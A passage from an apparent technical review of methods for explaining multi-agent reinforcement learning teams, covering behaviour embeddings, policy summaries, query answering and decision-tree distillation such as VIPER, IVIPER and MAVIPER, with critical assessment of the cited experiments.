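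A two-agent game illustrates why two levels are useful. Each agent can enter region A or region B. Both earn 1 per step when each is in a region and at least one is in A, and nothing if both are in B. Across 50 training runs, each agent learned to go to A in some runs and B in others. Clustering the agents separately gives two behaviours for each, which could combine in four ways, but the team embeddings formed three main clusters, one for each rewarded combination.

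The embeddings can also show differences that don't appear in the returns. In another environment, three agents could each climb any of three hills. Two training runs ended with similar returns, but the team embeddings were far apart. The agents' own embeddings showed that agent 1 behaved the same way in both runs, while agents 0 and 2 chose different hills.

Omidshafiei and colleagues compared MOHBA with a version that had no separate agent embeddings. On the hill task, MOHBA reproduced actions with an error of 1.3, compared with 6.9 for the other version. The clusters were about equally tight, with average distances between trajectories in the same cluster of 0.17 and 0.18.

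To see how much information the team embedding retained, the researchers used it to predict how far apart the three agents finished, with the distances divided into five classes of equal size. The predictions were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The embedding clearly contains information about these distances, but an analyst who looked only at the clusters would miss some differences in where the agents ended up.

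The most realistic test used hide-and-seek agents that OpenAI had trained. People had labelled four stages of the agents' training: running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. Omidshafiei and colleagues trained MOHBA on 100 episodes from each stage, without the labels. In a plot of the embeddings coloured by stage, the clusters matched the labels well.

This is good evidence that the embeddings can separate different policies. Explaining one finished team is harder, because all its episodes come from the same policies and differ mainly in their starting positions and random events. Someone also has to watch episodes from each cluster to find out what it represents, such as "fort building", because the embeddings don't label the clusters.

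### MEASE: a timed script of joint actions

MEASE, by Wai and colleagues, produces a description that people can read directly. It stores recorded episodes in a memory based on adaptive resonance theory, a family of networks that learn by comparing each new input with stored templates. The memory works as follows:

1. Describe each time step as an event, consisting of the agents' actions and the time.
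2. Find the best-matching event template. If the match passes a threshold called the vigilance, update the template. Otherwise store the event as a new one.
3. Set the current event's activation to 1 and reduce the earlier ones by a fixed fraction. With a reduction of 10 per cent, three successive events end at 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which preserves their order.
4. At the end of the episode, compare the pattern of activations and the outcome, such as a win or a loss, with the stored episode templates, and again update or add one.

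The vigilance largely determines the number of clusters, which the analyst doesn't choose directly. Wai and colleagues set it to 1 for events, so only exact matches merge, and to 0.25 for episodes, where the match is a cosine similarity. If we ignore the fading, two episodes that each contain ten different events can merge if they share just three. In a task where three agents balance a ball on a platform, the memory reduced 99,964 events to 3,883 event templates and 59 episode templates. A different vigilance would give a different number of templates, so this result doesn't show that the team has exactly 59 strategies. The order in which the episodes arrive can also affect the templates, as the random start does in K-means. Wai and colleagues do not report how sensitive the results are to the vigilance or the order.

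To turn a template into an explanation, MEASE divides the episode into equal time intervals and averages the events in each one. It then keeps only the actions that at least two agents take and merges consecutive intervals with the same actions.

In the result for a battle between four tanks and four enemies in the strategy game StarCraft II, the tanks move west, away from the enemies, on steps 1 to 3. They spread out north and south on steps 4 to 6, move west again, and advance east on steps 10 to 12. From step 13 they concentrate their fire on enemy 1, then 4, then 2, then 3.

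Wai and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by making the agents follow it instead of their networks, in ten runs of 1,000 episodes each. The agents won 93.2 per cent of the time when following the explanation and 93.7 per cent when following the original policy. The paper's abstract reports "93% of the original MARL policy performance", which seems to be the explanation's win rate misreported as a ratio. The ratio of the two win rates is 99.5 per cent.

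They also changed parts of the script. Altering one of the two directions at step 4 lowered the win rate to 88.1 per cent, and a further change at step 8 lowered it to 69.9 per cent. Without the spreading moves, it fell to 19.8 per cent. These changes show which parts of the script matter for winning, which a description of the moves alone would not show.

The nearly equal win rates measure performance, not fidelity, and the paper doesn't report how often the script and the networks choose the same actions. The test seems to have been run on the tank battle, since the changes involve steps in that script. Wai and colleagues rate this scenario as low in randomness, so a fixed sequence of moves has a good chance of working. They report no such test for the platform task, where object positions are random.

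More importantly, the script is organised by time step and contains no information about what the agents observed. Suppose the tanks stop firing at enemy 1 after step 15. They may have destroyed it, it may have moved out of range, or another enemy may have become more dangerous. The script is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't explain the switch or predict what the tanks would do if enemy 1 survived. Wai and colleagues leave adding state information to future work. The two-agent rule also removes anything that only one tank does, such as luring the enemy away.

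In the user study, 31 people watched ten episodes, first without and then with the explanations, and rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The median ratings for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0 for both the tank battle and a longer mission with eight targets. Participants rated, for example, whether the explanation contained accurate information, which they had little means of checking. The study didn't test whether participants could predict what the team would do, or compare MEASE with another explanation.

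### Policy summaries and answers to questions

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) describes behaviour by conditions instead of clock time. The user first lists yes-or-no facts, called predicates, such as "victim detected" or "fire extinguished". An abstract state records which predicates are true for each agent. A program runs the trained team, translates every step into an abstract state and counts how often each joint action leads from one abstract state to another.

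Their main example has one drone and two ground vehicles. Rescuing a victim takes the drone and one vehicle, removing an obstacle takes both vehicles, and any robot can put out a fire. Six predicates for each of the three robots give $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ possible joint states, but the team reached only 63 of them, with 577 transitions between them.

Even 63 states are too many to read, so the method summarises them by the most probable path from the start to the completion of all tasks. The probability of a path is the product of its transition probabilities. If a transition with probability $p$ has length $-\log p$, the most probable path is also the shortest, and a standard shortest-path algorithm can find it quickly. The summary keeps only the steps that complete a task. In the example, the drone and vehicle 2 rescue the victim, then the two vehicles remove the obstacle, and then the drone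 puts out the fire.

The most probable path may be rare. In the largest search-and-rescue test, it had 24 states. If each of its 23 transitions had a probability of 0.9, the team would follow the whole path in only about 9 per cent of episodes. The path may also combine parts of different episodes. If some episodes go from A through X to B, and others from C through X to D, the abstraction also allows A through X to D. Boggess and colleagues call the abstraction sound because every transition in it occurred at least once, but this doesn't guarantee that every path through it occurred.

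The method also answers three types of question: when agents do something, why they don't do it in a given state, and what they do under given conditions. For "When does the drone rescue the victim?", it works as follows:

1. Collect the abstract states where the drone rescues the victim, and separately those where it doesn't.
2. Find the shortest logical formula that is true of the first group and false of the second.
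3. Turn the formula into a sentence with a template.

To answer a "why not" question, the program uses the same procedure to find how the user's state differs from states where the action happens. For a "what" question, it counts the agents' actions under the given conditions and reports the most frequent relevant one.

An older single-agent version of this method gives a confusing answer when applied directly to the example. The answer is that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and vehicle 1 doesn't detect the fire, or when it detects the victim and vehicle 1 doesn't detect the obstacle. This leaves out the fact that a rescue takes two robots. Boggess and colleagues therefore add a relevance filter, which uses knowledge of the task to select the agents, predicates and combinations of actions that matter. With the filter, the answer is that the drone rescues the victim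 when it and one of the vehicles both detect the victim.

The filtered answer is clearer, but the information that rescues require cooperation was supplied to the filter in advance rather than learned from the team's behaviour. The filter can also hide unexpected habits. If a team had learned to delay rescues while a vehicle was near the fire, the filter would remove the fire from the answer as irrelevant.

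Filtering greatly reduces computation, because the time to find the formula can grow exponentially with the number of agents and predicates. On a laptop, the unfiltered method failed to answer "when" and "why not" questions within an hour for the largest teams in search and rescue, foraging and warehouse tasks. With the filter, the slowest answer took 3.9 seconds, for a warehouse with 19 robots. Every summary took less than a second.

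*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) points out that the answers describe likely paths, not one particular run. It also concludes that they are reliable because they come directly from the module that generates the behaviour. This conclusion is too generous, because the answers come from a sample of the module's behaviour, described with predicates that the user chose. They therefore can't include an influence that no predicate captures.

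### What users understood

The 2022 study tested understanding instead of relying only on ratings. Its 116 participants answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with the summary charts and 0.9 with animations of the same path. They averaged 5.2 out of 6 with answers from the filtered method and 2.3 with answers from the unfiltered one.

The reported statistics overstate the certainty of these results. A paired test on 116 people has 115 degrees of freedom, but the paper gives 462 and 1,390, as if every answer were a separate, unpaired observation. The differences are so large that a correct analysis would probably still confirm them.

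Participants answered twice as many questions correctly with the charts as with the animations, but they rated the charts significantly higher on only one of seven measures, completeness. People can apparently like an explanation without learning much from it, which is a reason for caution about MEASE's ratings, since they came without a test of understanding.

### From joint records to separate logs

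The 2022 method needs a record of all the agents' states at every step, but robots in the field may have only their own logs and no common clock. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) adapts the summaries and answers to this situation. Both papers train teams with the same algorithm, Shared Experience Actor-Critic, so the main change is in the data available to the explanation method.

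The new summary is a Hasse diagram, a graph that shows which tasks must come before others and leaves the rest unordered. For one episode, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Extract the sequence of completed tasks from each agent's log.
2. Create a node for each task and list the agents that completed it.
3. Draw an arrow from each task to the next one in the same agent's log.
4. Remove arrows that other arrows already imply.

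Suppose robot 1 opens a door and robot 2 fetches a battery, and then they lift a crate together. Robot 3 maps the cellar. The diagram has arrows from the door and the battery to the crate, but none between the door and the battery. The mapping has no order relative to the other tasks. Boggess and colleagues prove that no path through such a diagram contradicts an agent's log, and that each agent's full sequence of tasks appears along some path.

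Answers to questions now distinguish what is certain from what is possible. For example, the answer to "When do robots 1 and 2 lift the crate?" would be that the door and battery tasks must be complete, and that the mapping may need to be. But "must" is stronger than the evidence, because the logs only record that robot 1 opened the door first. The answer would be the same if robot 1 did this in every episode out of habit, even though the task didn't require it.

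The researchers tested the method in four grid worlds. One of them, pressure plate, is new, and in it agents open doors for one another. The table gives the results for the largest team in each world, based on 100 episodes. The baseline draws a separate graph for each agent, showing all the task sequences that agent followed. The last two columns show how many conditions the new method found for "when" questions.

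| Environment | Agents | Tasks | Nodes in one Hasse diagram | Nodes in baseline | Certain conditions | Possible conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 534 | 9 | 2 |
| Foraging | 9 | 9 | 10 | 723 | 13 | 11 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 1,274 | 0 | 153 |
| Pressure plate | 7 | 6 | 7 | 265 | 8 | 3 |

Summaries and answers each took less than a second. The difference in size is misleading because a Hasse diagram covers one episode, while the baseline covers 100. A hundred diagrams of eight nodes have 800 nodes, more than the baseline's 534.

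Boggess and colleagues suggest showing the most frequent diagram as a representative. In search and rescue, each of the 100 episodes produced a different diagram, so no diagram was more frequent than the others. The researchers note that the number of arrows per diagram took only six different values, but two diagrams with the same number of arrows can describe different plans. To summarise the team, an analyst would need to group similar diagrams, which again means choosing a distance measure and a number of clusters.

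They also ran two small user studies, mainly with people in their twenties. In the first, 20 participants saw the three most frequent plans as tables and ordering rules. They answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 for the baseline, but again rated only completeness significantly higher. In the second, 21 participants did significantly better with the new answers on all three types of question, rated them higher on all seven measures and took no longer to respond. Part of this advantage arises because the baseline can't express that a task may happen. The "when" questions involved four robots and four tasks, so the results don't show whether people could use an answer like the one for the warehouse, which had 153 possible conditions and no certain ones.

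## Copying each agent's policy into a readable model

Distillation trains a readable model (the student) to imitate an agent's trained network (the teacher). The student assigns an action to every possible observation, whereas a summary of recorded behaviour gives no rule for situations outside the recordings.

The usual student is a decision tree. Each internal node compares one feature of the observation with a fixed number, and each leaf contains an action. A predator's tree might first check whether the prey is to the left, and then whether a teammate is within 2 metres of it. Milani and colleagues limit their trees to a depth of six, so each tree has at most 64 leaves, and explaining any one action takes at most six comparisons.

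### How small errors grow

The simplest way to train a student is to run the teacher, record what it observes and does, and fit a tree that predicts the actions from the observations. This plain imitation treats the task as ordinary classification, where one prediction doesn't affect the next input, but a policy's actions affect what it observes next. If a copied predator turns one step too late, it may end up on the far side of the prey, where the teacher never went. The student has no examples from there, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

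Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how bad this can get. They give each time step a cost between 0 and 1 and write $J$ for the expected total over $T$ steps. If the student's error rate is $\varepsilon$ on the states that the teacher visits, then

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

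Episodes in Milani and colleagues' experiments last 25 steps. At that length, an error rate of 1 per cent can lead to an extra loss as high as 6.25 out of a possible 25. Suppose that a single mistake ruins the rest of the episode. An average error rate of 1 per cent over 25 steps could mean that the student errs on the first step in 25 per cent of episodes and nowhere else. It then loses 25 in each of those episodes, or 6.25 on average over all episodes. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps, the expected loss is at most $0.01 \times (25 + 24 + \dots + 1) = 3.25$, which still grows with the square of the episode length.

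The bound is much better if the error rate is low on the states that the student itself visits:

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. With $u = 1$, the extra cost in the same example is at most 0.25. A value this small requires a task where the teacher can quickly recover from the student's mistakes. If losing sight of the prey for a moment means never catching it, $u$ can be as high as 25, and the bound is 6.25 again.

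The comparison between 6.25 and 0.25 also assumes that $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent in both cases. But the two error rates are measured on different states, and the student's own states may be harder to learn because they are more varied.

For an explanation, the natural cost is the number of times the student disagrees with the teacher. Each disagreement then adds 1 to the cost, so $u$ can't exceed 1 however dangerous the task is. A student that errs on 1 per cent of the states it visits disagrees with the teacher 0.25 times per episode on average. If the 1 per cent is instead measured on the states the teacher visits, the student might disagree up to 6.25 times per episode when it runs on its own.

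### DAgger: training on the student's own states

Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects examples from the states that the student reaches:

1. Run the teacher, record its observations and actions, and fit a first student.
2. Run the student. For each state it visits, record the action that the teacher would have chosen there.
3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and fit a new student to the whole collection.
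4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the student that does best in validation.

When the copied predator overshoots in step 2, it now produces examples of how the teacher would turn back. Early students make mistakes that later ones don't, so some examples become irrelevant. Ross and colleagues therefore let the teacher choose some actions during the first rounds, although they report that using the teacher's actions only in the first round often works best.

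Their analysis guarantees that after enough rounds, at least one of the students satisfies the better bound. The number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to $uT$, if each round includes enough episodes. In this bound, $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best possible student of the chosen kind on all the states collected. If no tree of depth 2 can represent the teacher's policy, $\varepsilon$ stays high however many rounds the algorithm runs.

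DAgger also requires a simulator in which to run the student and a way to compute the teacher's action in any state, so a log file alone is not enough. Both are available for a team of agents trained in simulation, but both may be unavailable for robots that someone else trained.

### VIPER: concentrating on critical states

DAgger treats every disagreement equally, so a small tree may use up its few comparisons on states where the choice hardly matters. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use the teacher's Q-function to avoid this. Their algorithm, VIPER, starts with the teacher as its current policy and repeats these steps:

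1. Run the current policy for several episodes.
2. Label each visited state with the teacher's action, and add the results to the earlier examples.
3. Draw a new training set from all the examples, choosing each one with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a decision tree to this training set with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one comparison at a time. The tree becomes the current policy.

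After the last round, VIPER returns the tree that did best in validation. The weight of a state $s$ in step 3 is

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the return the teacher expects and the second term is the expected return after the worst available action. Suppose the two actions in one state are worth 10 and 9.8, and the two actions in another are worth 10 and 0. The weights are 0.2 and 10, so VIPER draws an example of the second state 50 times as often. If the tree is too small to get both right, CART will favour the second.

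Some teachers have no Q-function because they learned only a probability for each action. For these teachers, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability as the Q-value. The weight then depends on how strongly the teacher favours some actions over others, which only roughly indicates how much the choice of action affects the return.

The method's theoretical basis is a slightly different quantity, $V(s) - Q(s,a)$, where $a$ is the action that the student chooses. Its expected sum over the student's episode equals the expected return that the student loses compared with the teacher. Bastani and colleagues use a corridor with 30 time steps to show how this loss differs from the number of disagreements. The agent starts in the middle, with a prize worth 30 through an opening near the left end and one worth 29.5 at the right end. The teacher walks left and turns into the opening. A student that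 always moves left disagrees with the teacher in only one cell, but misses the opening and earns nothing. A student that always moves right disagrees almost everywhere and earns 29.5.

Bastani and colleagues want a policy to deploy, so they rate the second student higher. Someone who wants to know what the teacher does would learn far more from the first. Weighting by return helps an explanation when it leads a small tree to copy the teacher's important decisions, but it can favour a student that succeeds in a different way from the teacher.

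VIPER's weight is cruder than this loss because it depends on the worst available action, even if the student would never choose it. A state with actions worth 10, 9.9 and 0 gets a weight of 10, even if the student only confuses the first two. In the corridor, attempting an impossible move ends the episode with no reward, so every cell where the choice matters has the same weight. The weights therefore don't make CART favor the student that moves right.

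The bounds don't carry over to VIPER either. DAgger's guarantee requires a training procedure whose average loss approaches that of the best student chosen in hindsight, and no known procedure does this for decision trees. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge this and present their tree-fitting method as a heuristic.

### Small enough to verify, but not always to read

Bastani and colleagues trained trees to copy a network that always won the Atari game Pong 21–0. The network played from the screen image, but the trees received only seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. For an average score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. VIPER's weighting makes trees smaller, but *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still don't achieve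 the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

A tree with 769 nodes is too large to read as a whole. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can trace the comparisons behind any single action in such a tree, but can't work through a deep tree themselves to predict what it will do. The tree for a simulated running robot needed 9,757 nodes to reach a reward of 4,014, while the network reached a reward of 4,189.

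Bastani and colleagues value trees mainly because software can check them. In a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games. A program that searches for violations of logical formulas then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The researchers added one comparison at the top of the tree, and the program proved in under five seconds that the corrected tree never loses.

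The original network did not have this fault, so the copying introduced it. A safety assessor can therefore rely on a proof about a tree only if the tree will control the agent. If the network stays in control, a proof that the tree is safe provides little evidence of what the network will do where the two disagree, and a fault in the tree may not exist in the network.

### IVIPER: one agent at a time

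Milani and colleagues' first algorithm for teams, IVIPER, applies VIPER to each agent separately. For agent $i$, it works as follows:

1. Run the team with the latest tree in control of agent $i$ and the original networks in control of its teammates. In the first round, agent $i$ also uses its network.
2. At every step, store the observations of all the agents and the actions that their networks choose.
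3. Resample the stored examples by weight.
4. Fit a tree that predicts agent $i$'s action, and return to step 1.
5. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best alongside the teammates' networks.

The algorithm then starts again with the next agent. The weight is VIPER's, except that the critic needs to know what everyone does:

$$\tilde{\ell}_i(x) = V_i(x) - \min_{a_i} Q_i\bigl(x, a_i, a_{-i}^*\bigr)$$

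Here $x$ contains all the agents' observations, and $a_{-i}^*$ are the actions the teammates' networks choose. The teammates' actions matter because agent $i$'s choice may be important only in combination with theirs, as in the matching game.

For teams trained by value decomposition, IVIPER calculates the weight from the agent's own part of the Q-function. The weight is the difference between two values of that part, so any arbitrary constant in it cancels out.

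IVIPER treats a student's teammates as part of its environment. Milani and colleagues say that this works well when only one agent needs a readable policy, or when the agents don't have to coordinate. For example, an operator who replaces a single robot's network with a tree will use the tree in the same conditions in which IVIPER trained and selected it, but replacing every network at once changes those conditions.

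### Two doors

Suppose two agents each choose the left or right door and earn 1 if they choose the same one. Both can see a lamp that is off in 80 per cent of states, red in 10 per cent and blue in 10 per cent. The teachers both go left when the lamp is off and right when it is red or blue. Each student is a decision tree with a single yes-or-no test for one colour, so it can respond to red or blue but not both.

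| Lamp | Share of states | Teachers | Student that tests for red | Student that tests for blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 80% | Left | Left | Left |
| Red | 10% | Right | Right | Left |
| Blue | 10% | Right | Left | Right |

Each student chooses differently from its teacher in 10 per cent of states and earns 0.9 on average when its partner is a teacher. If both agents use the tree that tests for red, they make the same mistake in the same states, so they always choose the same door and earn 1.0. If one tests for red and the other for blue, they make mistakes in different states and earn only 0.8.

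IVIPER cannot identify the better pair. Choosing the wrong door reduces the reward by 1 in every state, so all the weights are equal, and both trees score 0.9 in validation because the partner is always a teacher. Chance differences in the training data therefore determine which tree each agent gets. The problem would not arise if the trees could represent the teachers perfectly, so it is most serious for the small trees that people can read.

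Even the pair that earns 1.0 is not a perfect copy, because both agents choose the wrong door whenever the lamp is blue.

Longer tasks add another difficulty. DAgger trains a student on the states it will actually reach. IVIPER covers the states that follow from an agent's own mistakes but not those that follow from mistakes its teammates' trees will make, because the teammates are still the original networks during training. If one copied predator tends to arrive late, its partner's tree may have no sensible action for the gap in the formation, because it learned alongside a network that arrived on time. Milani and colleagues designed their second algorithm, MAVIPER, to address these problems by growing a team's trees together.

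### Arguments that compete

*MARLeME* (Kazhdan, Shams and Liò, 2020) uses a student model that can directly represent an agent giving way to a teammate, whereas a decision tree, which divides up the observations, has no direct way to do so. The student consists of arguments of the form "if this condition holds, agent $i$ should do this". Two arguments conflict if they recommend different actions to the same agent, or the same action to different agents. Each argument has a value, and when two conflict, the one with the higher value wins.

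Their main test is a simulated football game in which three learning agents, the takers, try to win the ball from four keepers that follow a fixed program. Suppose three arguments apply at some moment:

- Taker 2 should mark keeper 3 (value 9).
- Taker 1 should mark keeper 3 (value 6).
- Taker 1 should mark keeper 2 (value 4).

The first argument defeats the second because one marker is enough. The second can then no longer defeat the third, so taker 1 marks keeper 2. Without the argument about its teammate, taker 1 would have marked keeper 3. The explanation of taker 1's action therefore includes how the two takers divide the work.

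The user has to supply the arguments. MARLeME learns only their order, as follows:

1. For each recorded step, find all the arguments that apply, and separate those that recommend the action the agent took from those that don't.
2. For every pair with one argument from each group, add 1 to the count in favour of the argument that matched.
3. Delete all counts below a chosen threshold. This is meant to remove circular preferences.
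4. Sort the arguments so that the remaining preferences hold. Where they leave the order open, use a default order that the user provides.

Suppose "tackle the ball" and "mark keeper 3" both apply in 40 recorded steps, and the taker tackles in 30 of them and marks in 10. With a threshold of 20, only the count for tackling is high enough to keep, so tackling ranks higher. With a threshold of 35, both counts are too low, and the ranking follows the user's default order. The extracted ranking can therefore reflect what the user already believed. The ranking is also fixed. If the taker tackles when a teammate is behind it and marks otherwise, a student that ranks tackling higher will be wrong in 10 of the 40 steps unless the user included that condition.

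Kazhdan and colleagues gave the takers 51 arguments from earlier work on the game, such as "mark the keeper you are closest to". The three extracted models chose the same action as their original agents in 86, 68 and 84 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, all three match at once on about 49 per cent of steps. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 38 to 68 per cent.

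For all three takers, the highest-ranked argument was to tackle the ball when closest to it. Taker 2's next four arguments all concerned keeper 3, taker 3's all concerned keeper 4, and taker 1's concerned keepers 2 and 3. Kazhdan and colleagues conclude that the takers had specialised in different opponents. This is least certain for taker 2, whose student was wrong in nearly a third of cases. The students took 10.7 seconds on average to win the ball, compared with 9.6 for the original agents, and the times varied widely between episodes.

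MARLeME learns from recordings alone, so it is plain imitation and has no protection against errors that build up. Instead of deep networks, the original takers used an older method that divides the observations into overlapping tiles, and such policies may be easier or harder to copy than deep networks.

Kazhdan and colleagues also applied the method to a single-agent task, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The student's agreement with the original policy was 93 per cent, but it had 1,200 arguments, three for each of 400 combinations of position and speed, which makes it a lookup table written as rules. They drew it as a map of actions, which is much easier to read than the arguments.

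### Logic programs

A tree or a list of arguments usually needs a separate test for each object. A logic program can use variables, so one rule covers "any vehicle crossing the junction", whether there are two vehicles or fifteen. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) learns such programs from recorded behaviour. The user first defines predicates, such as "a requested shelf lies in this direction at this distance". The method translates each recorded state into these predicates and pairs it with the action the agent took. A search program then looks for the shortest set of rules that produces the recorded actions and not the alternatives.

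One of their tests used two warehouse robots trained with MAPPO. The rules for one robot included:

- Move forward if carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.
- Turn right if carrying a requested shelf and a goal is at least one cell to the east.
- Put down an unrequested shelf if there is a goal to the west and another robot at most one cell to the west.

The first two rules are sensible. The third might make room for a teammate, or it might be a coincidence in the recordings. The rules come from the best of ten training runs, and reading them does not show how much of the robot's behaviour they cover.

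Veronese and colleagues measure this with the activation rate, which is how often the rules recommend an action when the agent takes it. If a robot turned left 100 times and the rules recommended turning left in 20 of those states, the rate for that action is 20 per cent. For the whole program, the rate rose during training from about 8 per cent to almost 30 per cent, so even at the end the rules did not account for most of what the robots did.

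These figures are not comparable with MARLeME's. A logic program can recommend several actions in one state, and the activation rate doesn't penalise wrong recommendations, so a program that always recommended every action would score 100 per cent on every action. The scale is also unclear, because the paper describes the rate for the whole program as a sum over the actions. With four actions, a sum of 30 per cent would mean an average of 7.5 per cent per action.

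The rules worked best for picking up and putting down shelves, and this held when the researchers tested them on recordings from larger warehouses. Movement was harder to describe because, according to Veronese and colleagues, different movements can have the same result. For example, a robot can turn right by turning left three times.

They also tested which predicates mattered by randomly changing the values in the rules and measuring how far the activation rate fell. It fell most when they changed what the robot was carrying or where the requested shelves were, and least when they changed the other robot's position. They suggest that the predicate for other robots could probably be dropped. That may be true for these rules, but it doesn't show that the robots ignore each other, because the rules leave most of the movements unexplained, and movements are where one would expect robots to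 avoid collisions or divide up the shelves.

Comparisons between agents need similar caution. In the physical deception task, the two defenders' programs gave different actions for the same states almost as often as a defender's program and the adversary's did. Veronese and colleagues think each defender had learned to cover a different target. This is plausible, but two programs can also differ because each describes its agent poorly, so the distance between them does not directly measure the distance between the policies.

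### Readable policies without a teacher

Building a readable team, rather than explaining an existing one, may not require a teacher. In *Towards interpretable policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning tasks*, Crespi, Custode and Iacca evolve decision trees without a teacher. An evolutionary algorithm generates the comparisons in each tree, and the agents learn by trial and error which action belongs in each leaf. Each agent has its own population of trees. The algorithm forms teams by taking one tree from each population, scores every tree by the rewards its agent earns, and combines and mutates the better ones.

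In a battle between two groups on a grid, the evolved teams eliminated all their opponents in up to 98 per cent of cases. The opponents acted at random, so the result doesn't show how the trees would do against a competent team. Training was also slow. One run takes 960,000 episodes (60 teams per generation, 40 generations and 400 episodes per team), or about 30 hours on a 16-core machine. The trees also relied on 34 features the researchers had prepared from the raw observations. A follow-up, *A Population-Based Approach for Multi-Agent Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2023), tries to reduce the work by letting groups of agents share a population and starting from a partly handwritten tree.

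MIXRTs (mixing recurrent soft decision trees) trains soft decision trees by gradient descent, like a neural network. At each node of a soft tree, the observation follows both branches with different weights. The trees keep a memory of earlier observations, and a weighted sum combines the agents' values into an estimate for the team, as in value decomposition. Soft trees are easier to train than ordinary ones but harder to read, because each node combines many features and every leaf can influence the action.

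Policies trained this way have no fidelity problem, because the readable model is the policy. For the same reason, training one can't explain an existing team.

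## Training the decision trees of a team together

IVIPER trains and selects each agent's tree alongside its teammates' original networks, so it never tests whether the trees work together. MAVIPER, the second algorithm from Milani and colleagues, trains all the agents' trees together. HYDRAVIPER, a 2025 successor, still trains the trees to improve the team's performance but fits each one separately, which is much faster.

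### MAVIPER: growing the trees in turn

Each round of MAVIPER has four steps:

1. Run the team with the latest trees in control of every agent. In the first round, the original networks are in control.
2. For every state the team visits, record the action that each agent's network would choose, and add these examples to the earlier ones.
3. For each agent, draw a training set from all the examples, favouring states where that agent's action matters.
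4. Grow the agents' trees together, one level at a time.

After the last round, MAVIPER keeps the set of trees that performs best as a team. In the two-doors game, it would keep the matching trees rather than the mismatched ones. Step 1 also gives each tree examples of the situations that its teammates' trees lead to.

To add a level to agent 1's tree in step 4, MAVIPER goes through that agent's training examples and predicts whether each agent's finished tree will choose the same action as its network. Because the trees aren't finished, it follows each agent's partial tree to the branch that the example falls into, fits a complete tree to the training data for that branch, and uses that tree's action as the prediction. If too few trees are predicted to match their networks, it drops the example. It then uses the remaining examples to choose agent 1's new comparisons and moves on to agent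 2.

In their experiments, Milani and colleagues kept a training example only if at least $N-1$ of the $N$ agents' trees would choose the right action. Suppose three robots must cover three targets, and in some state the trees for robots 2 and 3 would both send their robots to the wrong target. The team will probably fail there whatever robot 1 does, so the example is dropped, and robot 1's tree can use its few comparisons on other states.

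This rule drops a larger share of examples in larger teams. If each tree is right in 80 per cent of states and the errors are independent, a team of three loses about 10 per cent of its examples and a team of ten loses about 62 per cent. The rule also makes the trees less useful as explanations. A tree still outputs an action in the dropped states, but that action may have little to do with the network's, and the tree doesn't show which states were dropped.

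For step 3, MAVIPER weights each state by how much agent $i$ would lose by taking its worst action, averaged over what its teammates might do:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\Bigl[Q_i\bigl(x, a_i^*, a_{-i}\bigr) - \min_{a_i} Q_i\bigl(x, a_i, a_{-i}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $x$ contains all the agents' observations and $a_i^*$ is the action that agent $i$'s network chooses. IVIPER uses the same difference but assumes that the teammates take their networks' actions. For teams with opponents, the published formula averages over the opponents' actions and doesn't specify what the teammates do.

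### The 2022 experiments

Milani and colleagues tested both algorithms in cooperative navigation, physical deception and predator-prey, using MADDPG networks as teachers. They limited the trees to a depth of 2, 4 or 6, ran each method with 10 random seeds, and evaluated the results over 100 episodes.

Milani and colleagues used two baselines, plain imitation from recordings and fitted Q-iteration. Fitted Q-iteration uses a tree to estimate the Q-function and picks the action with the highest estimate. It needed the observations sorted into ten bins, and they acknowledge that better bins might have improved it.

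When only one agent used a tree of depth 6, MAVIPER kept more than 75 per cent of the original performance in every environment. IVIPER did too, except for the adversary in physical deception. The adversary has no teammates, and Milani and colleagues note that the two algorithms are the same in that case, so the difference probably comes from chance or from the settings. IVIPER had 50 training rounds in that environment, while MAVIPER had 100.

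The methods differed more when a whole team used trees. The table shows results at depth 4 against opponents that used their original networks.

| Team's policies | Defenders cover both targets | Adversary reaches the real target | Predators' contacts with prey per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 90% | 62% | 2.54 |
| MAVIPER | 76% | 71% | 1.37 |
| IVIPER | 32% | 77% | 0.88 |
| Plain imitation | 26% | 77% | 0.61 |
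| Fitted Q-iteration | 0% | 58% | 0.14 |

MAVIPER's defenders covered both targets more than twice as often as IVIPER's, and their trees suggest that they did so by dividing the work. In five of the runs, one MAVIPER defender mostly used features of the first target and the other mostly used features of the second, while both IVIPER defenders concentrated on the real target. This is some of the best evidence that training trees together can preserve a division of labour. When Milani and colleagues trained new adversaries to beat each set of defenders, MAVIPER's were also the hardest to exploit.

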